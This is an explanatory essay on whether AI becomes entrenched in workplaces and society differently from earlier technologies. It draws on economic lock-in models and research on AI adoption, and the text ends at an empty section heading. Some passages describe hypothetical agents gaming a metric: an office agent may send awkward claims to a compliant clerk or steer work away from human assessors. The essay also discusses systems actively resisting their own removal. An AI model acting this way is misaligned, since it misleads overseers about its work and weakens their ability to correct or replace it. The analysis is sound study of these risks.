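# Whether AI entrenches itself in its surroundings differently from earlier technologies

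## What the dispute is about

People arrange their work and lives around the technologies they use, which over time makes those technologies hard to remove. A town laid out for cars is awkward to live in without a car. A bank that has kept its accounts on the same kind of computer for thirty years pays heavily to change it. Offices, hospitals and government departments are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers disagree about whether it will become entrenched in the same way. Some expect it to follow the earlier pattern, with similar drawbacks and similar chances to correct mistakes. Others think something about AI will make it harder to remove than earlier technologies.

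Suppose an insurance office buys an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can take actions (reading files, sending letters, updating records) as well as produce text. At first the agent drafts replies to claimants and the clerks check them. Within two years the manager has redesigned the claim forms so that the agent can read them, stopped hiring trainees, and promised customers same-day answers. The agent's memory holds details of past cases that nobody wrote down elsewhere. The assessors who used to judge claims by hand have left or are out of practice. If the manager now decides to drop the agent, she can easily cancel the subscription, but she also has to change the forms back, hire and train assessors, reconstruct the case histories, and explain to customers why an answer takes a week.

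*Environment entrenchment* is the process by which work, skills, rules, infrastructure and information adapt to a technology until it becomes difficult to remove. Most of the difficulty comes from the forms, habits and promises that surround the agent, and very little comes from the agent itself.

Economics has two older terms for related ideas. *Path dependence* means that today's options and outcomes depend on the order of earlier events, including accidental ones. For example, the manager may have bought this agent because two senior assessors resigned in the same month and a supplier happened to be offering a free trial. Had they resigned a year later, she might have trained successors instead. Path dependence does not mean that anyone is stuck, but *lock-in* does. It is a state in which leaving an established option costs more than any single adopter gains by leaving. If every insurer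 in the region promises same-day answers, an office that goes back to hand assessment on its own loses customers, even if all the insurers would be better off going back together.

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" differently from economists. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), favours a definition on which a feature of society locks in when uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out drops sharply. He grants that nobody can say exactly how large the drop must be. The economic definition is similarly imprecise, since with enough money and time the manager can always leave. "Irreversible" nearly always means expensive and slow to reverse. Redesigning the forms costs the same whether or not anyone opposes the change, and this is *passive resistance to reversal*. If the supplier hears of the plan and withholds the case histories,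 the obstacle grows in response to the attempt, and this is *active resistance*. Much of the argument about AI concerns whether the system itself could ever actively resist reversal.

### System, supplier and category

The office uses a particular model (the system), buys from a particular company (the supplier), and relies on AI in general (the category). It can be stuck with one of these and still be free to drop another.

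In *Up the Stack* (2026), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Akash Kapur, a visiting fellow there, illustrate how much these levels can differ. They find that very little ties customers to a given model. At least three companies produce models that perform alike, and routing tools let a business switch between models with hardly any work. There are exceptions. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, users attached to its manner protested until the company brought it back. Changing suppliers is harder, because conversation histories, document indexes and custom workflows accumulate inside one company's product, and multi-year contracts make it harder still to leave. They warn that an agent embedded in every team could become "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired" unless someone builds in portability from the start.

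Narayanan and Kapur expect AI to become an essential part of most knowledge work, and they expect some people to lose the skill of doing their tasks unaided. Changing supplier does not reverse this loss, since a clerk who can no longer assess a claim alone is no better off with a rival's agent. The office has lost *fallback capacity*, the ability to carry on a function at an acceptable standard after the AI is removed. The remedies in *Up the Stack*, such as interoperability standards and portability requirements, would reduce dependence on the supplier but would not bring the assessors back. They might even deepen reliance on AI as a category, because a buyer who can always change supplier has less reason to hesitate.

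### The normal-technology view

Narayanan also co-wrote the best-known case for continuity, *AI as Normal Technology*, with Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay in April 2025. They mean the title as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool, and argue that treating it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. They predict that this will stay true for as far ahead as anyone can sensibly plan, and that the large effects will take decades because organisations change slowly. They say people should remain in control of AI, which they think is possible without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

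Narayanan and Kapoor focus less on intelligence than on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and in their history people do the modifying. Electric motors brought factories little benefit until owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. Those changes were also environment entrenchment, and they produced the gains. The essay rejects the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, explains the core of this view. A long causal chain runs from a more capable model to an effect on society, and people can intervene at many points along it. Many of the limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

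A "normal" technology can still be harmful and hard to undo. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, lists what is normal in the history of technology: financial bubbles, monopolies that governments have to break up or tame, lost jobs, and an early period of safety chaos before regulation catches up. Narayanan himself told the magazine Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to respond to social media. The guide says flatly that AI is not going away. Both sides therefore expect AI as a category to become entrenched, and the dispute is not about whether that happens.

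The normal-technology view adds confidence in *corrective pressure*, meaning markets, law, politics and social resistance when they push a technology's use back towards what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

### The case for a difference in kind

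The opposing view has no single founding text. Its most prominent defenders, at the AI Futures Project, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and then transforms the world within a few years. Their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, names self-improvement as the main disagreement. They expect AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years and to emerge so capable that today's estimates of its limits will be worthless. Most of this literature is about how much AI will change the world, and only some of it is about how hard AI will be to remove. It offers four arguments on that narrower question.

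One proposed difference is that an AI system may have goals. A *goal-directed system* selects actions by their expected effect on an objective, so it may act on its surroundings to serve that objective. A May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, imagines an AI that starts a coffee business to fulfill a person's request for coffee. In the insurance office, an agent that selects actions for short response times might steer claims away from the slow human assessors, who would then lose their skill sooner.

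Another proposed difference is speed. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, whatever cautious hospitals do, which would leave less time to notice a mistake before much else depends on it. A third is opacity. *ai is not normal technology* holds that models largely become harder to interpret as they become more intelligent, and a manager who cannot find out what an agent does cannot specify its replacement. The last is that AI could replace the people who supply corrective pressure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes an earlier warning of a "gradual handing-over of control from humans to AI systems" under competitive pressure.

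A person can hold any of these views without holding the others. For example, someone may doubt that AI will ever pursue goals and still worry that an office without assessors has nobody left to object.

### Three meanings of "in kind"

Calling AI's entrenchment "different in kind" can mean that it has a cause no earlier technology had, that familiar causes pass a threshold beyond which it can't be corrected, or merely that there is much more of it.

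The boldest claim is that AI entrenches itself through a new cause. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) says that no previous technology could accelerate its own development autonomously. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that any claim of discontinuity must rest instead on an AI agent's ability to replace the inferential step itself, whereas writing, printing and the calculator largely extended human reasoning and left it intact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is sceptical of claims that AI is fundamentally new, since automated planning, adaptive control, learning from feedback and software replication all have substantial histories. Substitution for inference is also less new than it sounds, since, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, most scoring of people for criminal risk or insurance still relies on decades-old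 statistical methods. A defensible claim of a new cause probably has to be narrower, for example that a system's own choices can make it harder to remove.

The threshold claim does not require a new cause of entrenchment. Rulers have always wanted their arrangements to last, but they failed because they died, could not fix their successors' values, and faced revolt. Forethought's essay argues that an advanced AI built to enforce a constitution, with copies stored in several places, could remove those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for a milder scenario in which adoption might be too fast for regulators to intervene in time, though in April 2025 they had seen no example of this in consequential tasks. In other versions, AI slowly weakens economic and political institutions until they are liable to collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios,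 observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress, some without saying so.

On the third reading, AI differs from earlier technologies only in scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* comes close to this view when it says that what deserves attention is how broadly people can reuse one learned system and how easily they can connect it to tools and organisations. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likewise finds that most present uses fit the older pattern and that standards, audits and liability can govern them. A difference in scale can still be serious, but it does not call for a new theory of how technologies become entrenched.

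AI might entrench itself through a new cause, more widely, or past a threshold where attempts to pull back fail, and each claim needs different evidence. If researchers catch an agent rerouting work so that an office depends on it more, they have found a new cause, but the effect may be so slight that the manager can reverse it in an afternoon. A survey that finds AI in twice as many workplaces as the year before shows wider use, but not whether attempts to pull back would fail. Evidence for a threshold has to come from attempts at correction, including who tried, what it took, and whether the next attempt was harder. A society could cross such a threshold through contracts and lost skills alone, without any goal-directed system.

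Reassuring evidence is just as limited. Thompson observed in May 2026 that American growth was average and unemployment was under 5 percent. This fits the normal-technology view of how much AI had changed by then, but it has little bearing on whether an agent can obstruct its own removal. *ai is not normal technology* similarly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor slide from "gradual" to "continuous" to "normal", when a slow change can still be categorically different. The objection is only partly fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal, and they base their case on the causal chain between capability and impact. But the paper is right that the pace of adoption alone cannot settle whether AI is categorically different.

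### What the two sides agreed in November 2025

Three *AI 2027* authors wrote a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. It grew out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find no significant ones. The five agree that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it were developed and deployed within the next decade.

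Strong AGI here means something like "humans in the cloud". These are AI systems that match or beat the best people at learning, adapting, handling unfamiliar situations, working without supervision and coordinating with one another. They could do virtually everything people do, just as well, but faster and more cheaply.

The reasoning depends on what work is left for people. Without strong AGI, a worker whose task AI takes over can probably move to another, and when AI automates one part of a research process, the remaining parts limit overall progress. Strong AGI would, by definition, be at least as good as people at picking up new tasks, so it would take over the next task as well. Without strong AGI, the insurance assessors might end up supervising the agent and keep using some of their judgement, but with it there would be no obvious reason to employ them.

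The agreement is not quite symmetrical. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together. They do not expect a laboratory to produce it by enlarging models, because it would require real-world feedback, which limits the pace. If it arrived within a decade, their view would have failed, though their framework might still be useful if it arrived slowly. The *AI 2027* team, whose median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

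A good part of the dispute therefore depends on how capable AI becomes. Someone who expects strong AGI in five years and someone who expects it in fifty can agree on every detail of how an office comes to depend on an agent, and still disagree about whether AI's entrenchment will be normal. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change, more than disagreements about the technology. Their argument has some merit, given how similar the two camps' forecasts for the next few years are. But the joint statement also describes a development that would show one side to be wrong, so that part of the dispute is empirical.

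For the nearer future, the five agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 and that early 2029 will look much like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about science is worth watching in mathematics. *ai is not normal technology* reports that by May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

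Dependence that builds up while AI is still a normal technology could also determine how hard it is to pull back after strong AGI arrives. Because a business can swap models cheaply, it can replace an ordinary model with a far more capable one that has the same access to files. The redesigned forms would still be in place, and no assessors would be left to take over.

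## Self-reinforcing adoption without any goal

Competition holds insurers to same-day answers, though no manager planned it and no agent worked towards it. Each office that promised such answers put a little more pressure on the next to do the same. Economists say an option has *increasing returns* when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. This can happen even if the technology has no goal. If increasing returns explain how AI becomes entrenched, economists have been studying the same process since the 1980s in typewriters, railways and video recorders.

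Returns can rise for several reasons. Engineers learn from machines in use and build the lessons into the next version. Manufacturers spread their fixed costs over more sales. Adopters also gain from matching one another. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it.

### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur published the standard model in 1989, after circulating a first version as a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers come to the market one at a time, each when their old machine wears out, so nobody can wait to see which technology wins. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buyer chooses whichever technology offers the higher payoff at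 that moment and keeps it for good.

A buyer's payoff is their own preference for a technology plus a bonus, r, for each earlier adopter of it. Suppose a buyer's favourite is worth 10, the other technology is worth 8, and r is 0.1.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who prefers A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |
| Buyer who prefers B | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |

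At first each buyer follows their own taste, so the gap in adopters between the two technologies moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. A buyer who prefers A gives up 2 by choosing B, but gains 0.1 for each adopter by which B leads. Once B leads by more than 20, the gain outweighs the preference, so both kinds of buyer choose B and its lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if A gets more than 20 ahead.

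*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as a case of gambler's ruin, in which a gambler bets on coin tosses until one side runs out of money. With the numbers above, each technology starts with an even chance of winning, and the market tips after a little over 400 buyers on average. If early luck puts B ten buyers ahead, its chance of taking the whole market rises to about three in four. An observer who knew every buyer's preferences and payoffs, but not the order of arrival, could predict that one technology would win but not which one.

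None of this happens if r is zero or negative. If r is zero, buyers always follow their own taste and the market settles at half and half. If r is negative, the technology that has fallen behind becomes more attractive, which pulls the market back towards an even split. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as it spreads because builders use up the good dam sites. He also allows for returns that rise for a while and then level off, in which case two technologies can share a market. To tell whether a technology that benefits from being popular will take over, one has to know how large the benefit is compared with people's reasons for preferring something else, and whether it continues as the technology spreads.

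### What it costs to go back

Suppose that B leads by 500. A buyer who prefers A would gain 2 by choosing it but lose 50 in bonuses, so she would choose A only if a subsidy exceeded 48. A buyer who prefers B would need more than 52. Earlier, when B led by 100, a subsidy just above 8 would have been enough for the buyer who prefers A.

Reversing the market takes more than one subsidy. Paying each new buyer just enough to choose A, until A is far enough ahead to win unaided, costs about 12,500 in total, spread over about 520 buyers. If the payments end when B's lead is down to 20, buyers who prefer A will again consider it without a subsidy, but B will almost certainly pull away again. Arthur describes the resulting problem for a government that wants to keep two such technologies in balance, such as road and rail freight. A small subsidy leaves the weaker technology excluded, while a large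 one drives out its competitor.

These sums are large but finite, and they don't increase in response to an attempt to revive A. B's lead makes the revival expensive, but nobody cuts B's price, lobbies the government or withholds anyone's records to prevent it. Arthur deliberately modeled technologies that are open to everyone and owned by nobody, so there is no one to respond. The price of reversal does grow while people wait, but it grows because more buyers choose B in the meantime. In the terms used earlier, this resistance to reversal is entirely passive.

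A government can also switch everyone at once, without paying people one by one. Arthur opens with the example of an island where drivers have to settle on one side of the road. Sweden seemed to fit this example, because its drivers had settled on the left while its neighbours on the mainland drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of Swedish voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963, and the whole country moved to the right on 3 September 1967. The preparations took four years and cost about 630 million kronor, which covered work such as new signs, rebuilt junctions and buses with doors on the other side.

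No subsidy could have persuaded a Swedish driver to switch sides early, since the first to do so would have crashed. Once the state moved everyone together, all the benefits of matching other drivers were on the new side from the first morning, and only the cost of conversion remained. Similarly, a rule that a person must assess every claim would remove the disadvantage of being the only slow insurer. But it would not supply the assessors, so the insurers' switch would be harder than that of Swedish drivers, who still had the skills they needed.

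### The argument about the keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the arrangement of letters on a typewriter. In the 1870s Christopher Sholes put the keys in the QWERTY order to stop his machine's type bars from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and schools taught it, so other manufacturers had to follow. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the layout survived because of when people adopted it, not because it was good. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a layout that was supposed to be much faster. But few typists learned it because few offices had Dvorak machines, and few offices bought them because hardly any typists knew the layout.

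The evidence that Dvorak's layout was better is weak, and much of it came from Dvorak. *The Dvorak Keyboard* recounts his results from a 1944 study by the US Navy, in which fourteen typists needed an average of 52 hours of retraining to regain their old speed. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and finds that QWERTY and its French and German counterparts were efficient solutions to the problems of their own settings.

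Liebowitz and Margolis turn this into a general objection in a second paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They say people use "path dependence" for three different claims and treat evidence for the weak ones as support for the strong one.

- First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects. The insurance manager picks one of two equally good agents and is still using it ten years later. Nobody has lost anything.
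- Second-degree path dependence means that the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. The agent proves unreliable on flood claims, which no test had covered. The manager may regret the choice, but she did not make a mistake given what she knew.
- Third-degree path dependence means that people could have had something better, that somebody knew it, and that they ended up with the worse option anyway.

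Only the last of these implies that a market has failed, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B improves faster and would be better for everyone if enough people used it. Each adopter looks only at the next payoff and chooses A. Liebowitz and Margolis ask why nobody profits from knowing that B is better. If someone owned B, the owner could pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that with a hundred expected adopters, the owner of B could afford to spend up to 2,090 on such inducements and the owner of A only 1,450. The bad outcome can last only if somebody knows that B is better and still fails to make money from it.

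Liebowitz and Margolis's main case is the contest between the home video formats Betamax and VHS. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* still lists VHS as an inferior technology that won. In Liebowitz and Margolis's account, Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years with Betamax, whose first tapes ran for an hour. VHS arrived in the summer of 1977 with machines that recorded for four hours, and within months it was outselling Betamax. Betamax lost its lead because buyers wanted to record a whole film or football game and did not much care how small the cassette was. In Arthur's terms, the lead was not yet large enough to outweigh buyers' preference for longer recordings.

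This is a good argument against assuming that whatever is entrenched must be bad, but a weaker one against the claim that entrenched things are hard to remove. Even if AI were excellent and every office were right to adopt it, the manager who wants to drop it would still face the same difficulties.

Ownership can also make switching either easier or harder. Companies own the leading AI models, so a rival with a better product can subsidise customers to switch, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. But the company that already has the customers can respond with a discount, a longer contract or a more awkward export format. The 48 in Arthur's example then rises to 55 or 60 because someone tried to leave. This is active resistance, which business schools have taught for decades as competitive strategy. An AI supplier that does this is behaving like other companies.

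### Delegation that spoils its own results

Arthur's formula offers one way to judge whether AI brings anything new. Some feedback loops give each adopter another way to raise the payoff to the next, which only increases r. The theory already covers these, even if r turns out to be very large. Other loops would require something the formula leaves out, such as preferences that change with use or an obstacle that responds to an attempt to leave.

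*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) is the most direct attempt to rewrite the formula for AI. It starts from five ways of using a language model. They range from accepting the output by default to arguing with all of it and accepting a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasons for it. People move between these habits according to how much they trust the model, how many errors they notice and how tiresome they find the checking. Those who mostly want to get through a lot of work tend to drift towards accepting by default, because mistakes are hard to spot in fluent text.

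In Arthur's model the intrinsic worth of a technology to a buyer is a fixed number. Hila replaces it, so that the payoff from delegating is

P(n)/C + rn

where n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort that it takes to get them, and rn is the familiar bonus for doing as others do. Delegating keeps C low, which makes it attractive from the start. But P depends on n. As more people delegate, undetected errors spread, and fewer people remain able to spot them. (Hila's equation has quality falling throughout, while the text lets it rise at low levels of use and fall only past a threshold.)

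Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand insurance offices can each either check every draft or delegate. An office's score is its quality divided by its effort, plus a bonus of r = 0.0015 for every office making the same choice, including itself. Checking gives a quality of 10 for an effort of 1.25, or 8 before the bonus. Delegating takes an effort of 1, and its quality starts at 10 but falls by 0.003 for every office that delegates. If all the offices check, each scores 9.5. The first to delegate scores about 10, and delegating stays better by half a point however many others have switched. Once all thousand delegate, quality is down to 7 and each office scores 8.5, a full point less than when they all checked. If a single office then goes back to checking, it scores only about 8.

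This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by making a choice that leaves them all worse off when everyone makes it. In Arthur's picture of a market locked into technology B, each new buyer benefits more from B than the last. In Hila's version, the offices benefit less and less but stay anyway. They should therefore be more willing to accept a common rule, since they would all gain from one, than contented adopters of a standard, who have no reason to ask for change.

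The result is also fragile. If quality falls by 0.004 per office instead of 0.003 and nothing else changes, delegating is better only until half the offices do it. After that, checking is better, so the market settles with five hundred offices doing each. The lock-in disappears because a technology that gets worse with popularity has *diminishing* returns once the damage outweighs the bonus. Hila recognises such mixed outcomes, in which a persistent minority goes on verifying, and a third outcome in which institutions impose audits and disclosure. Which of these to expect depends on how fast quality falls, but the paper offers only a model, without measurements, and nobody can currently quantify that rate for insurance claims or anything else.

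The cause here does not seem new. Herders who overgraze a common pasture are in the same position, and Hila draws on the classic work on collective action by Mancur Olson and Elinor Ostrom, which predates AI by decades. A feature more particular to AI is that delegation may also wear down the skill people need to notice the decline. In the example, if checking came to require an effort of 1.5 because assessors were out of practice, an office returning to it would get 6.7 instead of 8. Returning would then become less rewarding the longer the office had delegated.

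### Models that learn from the people they teach

Both Arthur and Hila treat people's tastes as fixed. Language models could change those tastes, since they learn from human writing and then supply a growing part of what people read. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues described this loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). A model picks up the beliefs common in its training data and repeats them to its users. The users come to hold those beliefs more firmly and write accordingly, and the next model learns from what they wrote. The paper suggests that over several rounds, opinion could lose its diversity and settle on a false belief that nobody has reason to revisit.

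"The Lock-in Hypothesis" formalises the idea that language models and their users reinforce each other's beliefs. It simulates this feedback with language models playing the people, then looks for signs of it in records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The diversity of topics in those conversations dropped suddenly when a new version of the model came out, and stayed down.

The simulations show that, under their assumptions, a feedback loop can form in which a model influences people's opinions and those opinions enter the training data of a later model. This result is useful but unsurprising. The conversation records are more interesting but harder to interpret, because a new version changes the model and may also change who uses it and what for. If a better model attracts people who need help with routine coding, conversations become less varied without any change in users'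 beliefs. A drop in variety at each release therefore fits the hypothesis but does not show that the full loop occurred.

If the loop is real, it goes beyond Arthur's 1989 formula, because adoption now changes the preferences that he took as given. But people have long shaped one another's preferences through schoolbooks, newspapers and sermons. By 2001, Loet Leydesdorff had combined Arthur's model with Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) describes a similar process in science that doesn't involve AI. Students spend years mastering one set of mathematical tools, referees trained on those tools judge the papers, and funding agencies favour proposals with preliminary results, which established methods produce most easily. Mabrok supports this account with historical examples but doesn't test what science would otherwise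 have found.

If everyone who preferred A learns to prefer B, the subsidy needed to bring a buyer back to A rises only from 48 to 52. The change in preferences has a larger effect on whether anyone wants to pay that subsidy. In Arthur's locked-in market, half the buyers still wish the other technology had won, and they might support a government that offered to switch. If those buyers have come to prefer the technology they use, they no longer have that reason to support a switch.

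### When AI does the choosing

The adopters in all these models are people. AI agents now make choices too, such as which products to buy, which papers to read and which applicants to shortlist. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues examined whether language models favour text written by other language models.

The researchers adapted their method from studies of hiring discrimination, which send employers matched applications that differ in one respect. They gave a model two options of the same kind, one described by a person and one by a language model, and had it choose. The options were consumer products, academic papers and films, and the models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several that anyone can download and run. The models consistently favoured the option described by a machine. Because the machine-written descriptions might have been better, the researchers gave the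 same choices to thirteen human research assistants, who showed only a slight preference for the machine's text, and not in every category.

The study compared the models with only thirteen people, and those models are now several generations old. It also measured choices between two paragraphs in a test, not purchases. Still, the finding suggests how adoption could reinforce itself. If insurers use agents to sort incoming letters, and the agents prefer letters in their own style, a claimant does better to have an AI write the letter. The more people use AI to read, the more useful it becomes for writing. In the same way, each format of video recorder made tapes in that format worth buying.

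In Arthur's model, a small bias repeated over hundreds of choices nearly always decides which technology wins. If AI agents that always prefer A replace one buyer in ten in the earlier market, where half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, the share who favour A rises from 50 to 55 percent. By the formula for gambler's ruin with an uneven coin, A's chance of taking the whole market then rises from one half to about 98 percent. The bias also makes the outcome less dependent on accident, since the order in which buyers arrive hardly matters any more.

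Engineers built video recorders to play only their own tapes, but nobody designed the models' preference for machine-written text, and a buyer may not know that her agent has it. This makes the preference a more awkward channel than the earlier ones, though it still works through r and the mix of buyers. It may also be easier to undo than most. Retraining the world's typists would mean changing millions of people one at a time, whereas a developer can remove a bias by changing the model, and every copy changes with it. Developers may not have a reason to do so, however, since companies that sell writing tools might not mind the bias.

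### Websites and code written for agents

The insurance manager redesigned her claim forms so that the agent could read them. Similar changes are happening on a larger scale. Some site owners now publish llms.txt, a plain summary of the site for language models, and many software projects include AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Xing Han Lù and colleagues, 2025) argues that it makes little sense to train agents to click through pages laid out for people, and that developers should instead build interfaces specifically for agents.

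This is the most familiar loop in the theory of lock-in. Arthur noted in 1983 that the most common real cases hardly resemble his model of random arrivals. In these cases, people adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and they and the surrounding machinery adjust to it. When conditions change, those adjustments keep the technology in use. His examples were the narrow gauge of British railways, the programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system.

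How hard such work is to undo depends on what people have rebuilt. A site owner who adds an llms.txt file for language models keeps the ordinary pages and can delete the file in a minute. But an owner who drops the ordinary pages because most visitors are now agents has to build them again if the agents go away. So the number of sites with an llms.txt file is a poor measure of entrenchment. A better measure would be the number of sites that have dropped their ordinary pages, or the number of insurers that no longer accept claims by post.

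Some pressures also work against adoption. Many publishers now block the programs that collect text for AI companies, because an agent that reads a page on someone's behalf doesn't look at the advertisements. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that scenarios of gradual decline, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, contain feedback that worsens the decline but none that restrains it. The same criticism applies to all loops of this kind. If each new agent on the web gives more publishers a reason to shut agents out, then r is negative for part of the web.

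Arthur's model cannot easily describe the entrenchment of a whole category of technology, because its buyers choose between A and B, while the alternative to AI may be to do without. Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), who want societies to use less digital technology, describe that situation in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*. Digital systems made larger and more complicated organisations possible, and those organisations now need digital systems to run. They call this a ratchet effect and think that it leaves individuals with little power to scale back on their own. Their evidence is a literature review, mostly about computers in general. This sort of ratchet existed long before language models, so finding one with AI would not show that AI is different.

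The loop comes closest to being new in software development. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), Schieferdecker describes a change in how the by-products of programming are used. Programmers used to read a specification to learn what to build. Now an agent reads it, derives a plan, writes the code and tests the result against the specification. People have long used logs to find faults, and agents now also draw on them as experience. Schieferdecker expects these changes to create new path dependencies and give more power to whoever controls the conditions under which software is made. The argument is conceptual and gives no figures on how many projects work this way or how hard it would be for them to stop.

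Some of these changes might make it easier to stop using AI. A plain-English specification complete enough for a coding agent is more than most human programmers ever get, so an office that dropped its agent would still have a good description of what the software is meant to do. But it would also have a great deal of code that nobody on the staff had written, and perhaps that nobody had read.

People made the adjustments to earlier technologies. Factory owners, for example, had to decide on and pay for each rebuilding of a factory around the electric motor. Coding agents produce many of the adjustments themselves in the course of ordinary work, including the instructions, tests and notes that later agents will rely on. This removes much of the cost and delay of rebuilding, so r could become much larger than it was for any earlier technology, though it would still be the same quantity. Machine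 tools have made parts for other machine tools since the nineteenth century, and an agent can leave behind a codebase that suits agents simply because that is the kind of code it writes, without choosing anything in order to be kept in use.

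## Systems that change their surroundings to meet an objective

A goal-directed system, by contrast, can gain from changing its surroundings, because its score nearly always depends partly on them. Suppose the insurance manager rates her agent by how often the clerks accept its drafts without changes. Better drafts would raise the acceptance rate, but so would drafts that are tiring to check, or sending awkward claims to the one clerk who never objects. She could not tell from the rate alone which had happened.

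The agent does not need to understand the office for this to happen. Training that rewards acceptance strengthens whatever behaviour leads to it, and some of that behaviour may work by changing the clerks. How much the training strengthens such behaviour depends on what the developer measures and how far into the future the training procedure counts rewards. Much of the research concerns recommender systems, the programs that choose which stories or videos people see next.

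### Predictions that change their target

A prediction is *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank then charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself false, as when a traffic service forecasts a clear road and so many drivers switch to it that it fills up.

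The problem is much older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true, as long as the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps.

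Standard machine learning assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with one that depends on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, then D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using that model. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data that it brings about:

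PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, there are two ways to lower the error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning (fitting the present data better) and steering (moving the data to where errors are smaller).

Suppose a news site forecasts what percentage of its sports fans will click on a sports story. Without extra prominence, 60 percent would. The site displays the story more prominently when the forecast is higher, and each point of the forecast above 50 adds 0.3 of a point to the percentage who click. (The structure comes from a coin-tossing example in Perdomo and colleagues, but the numbers are invented.) The site judges its model by average squared error, where lower is better.

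| Forecast | Fans who click | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, kept private | 60% | 0.240 |
| 60%, used for display | 63% | 0.234 |
| 64.3%, used for display | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 75%, used for display | 67.5% | 0.225 |

Once the site acts on its forecast of 60 percent, 63 percent click, so the forecast is too low. The site retrains and forecasts 63 percent, slightly more fans click, and after a few rounds the forecast and the click rate both settle at 64.3 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because it fits the data it produces and further retraining leaves it unchanged. Comparing the forecast with the clicks would then show no error.

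The forecast of 75 percent is off by seven and a half points, yet it has the smallest error in predicting individual readers, because it draws so many fans to the sports story that each reader becomes easier to guess. Retraining never reaches this forecast, because each round treats the current readers as fixed. A procedure that compared the readerships produced by different forecasts would select it. This difference matters for entrenchment because most systems already retrain on data that their own outputs have changed, but only some select outputs for the effects they will have.

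*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data they induce. The exaggerated forecast succeeds by that standard, but squared error doesn't measure whether readers are better off for clicking on more sport.

### Simulated readers and their tastes

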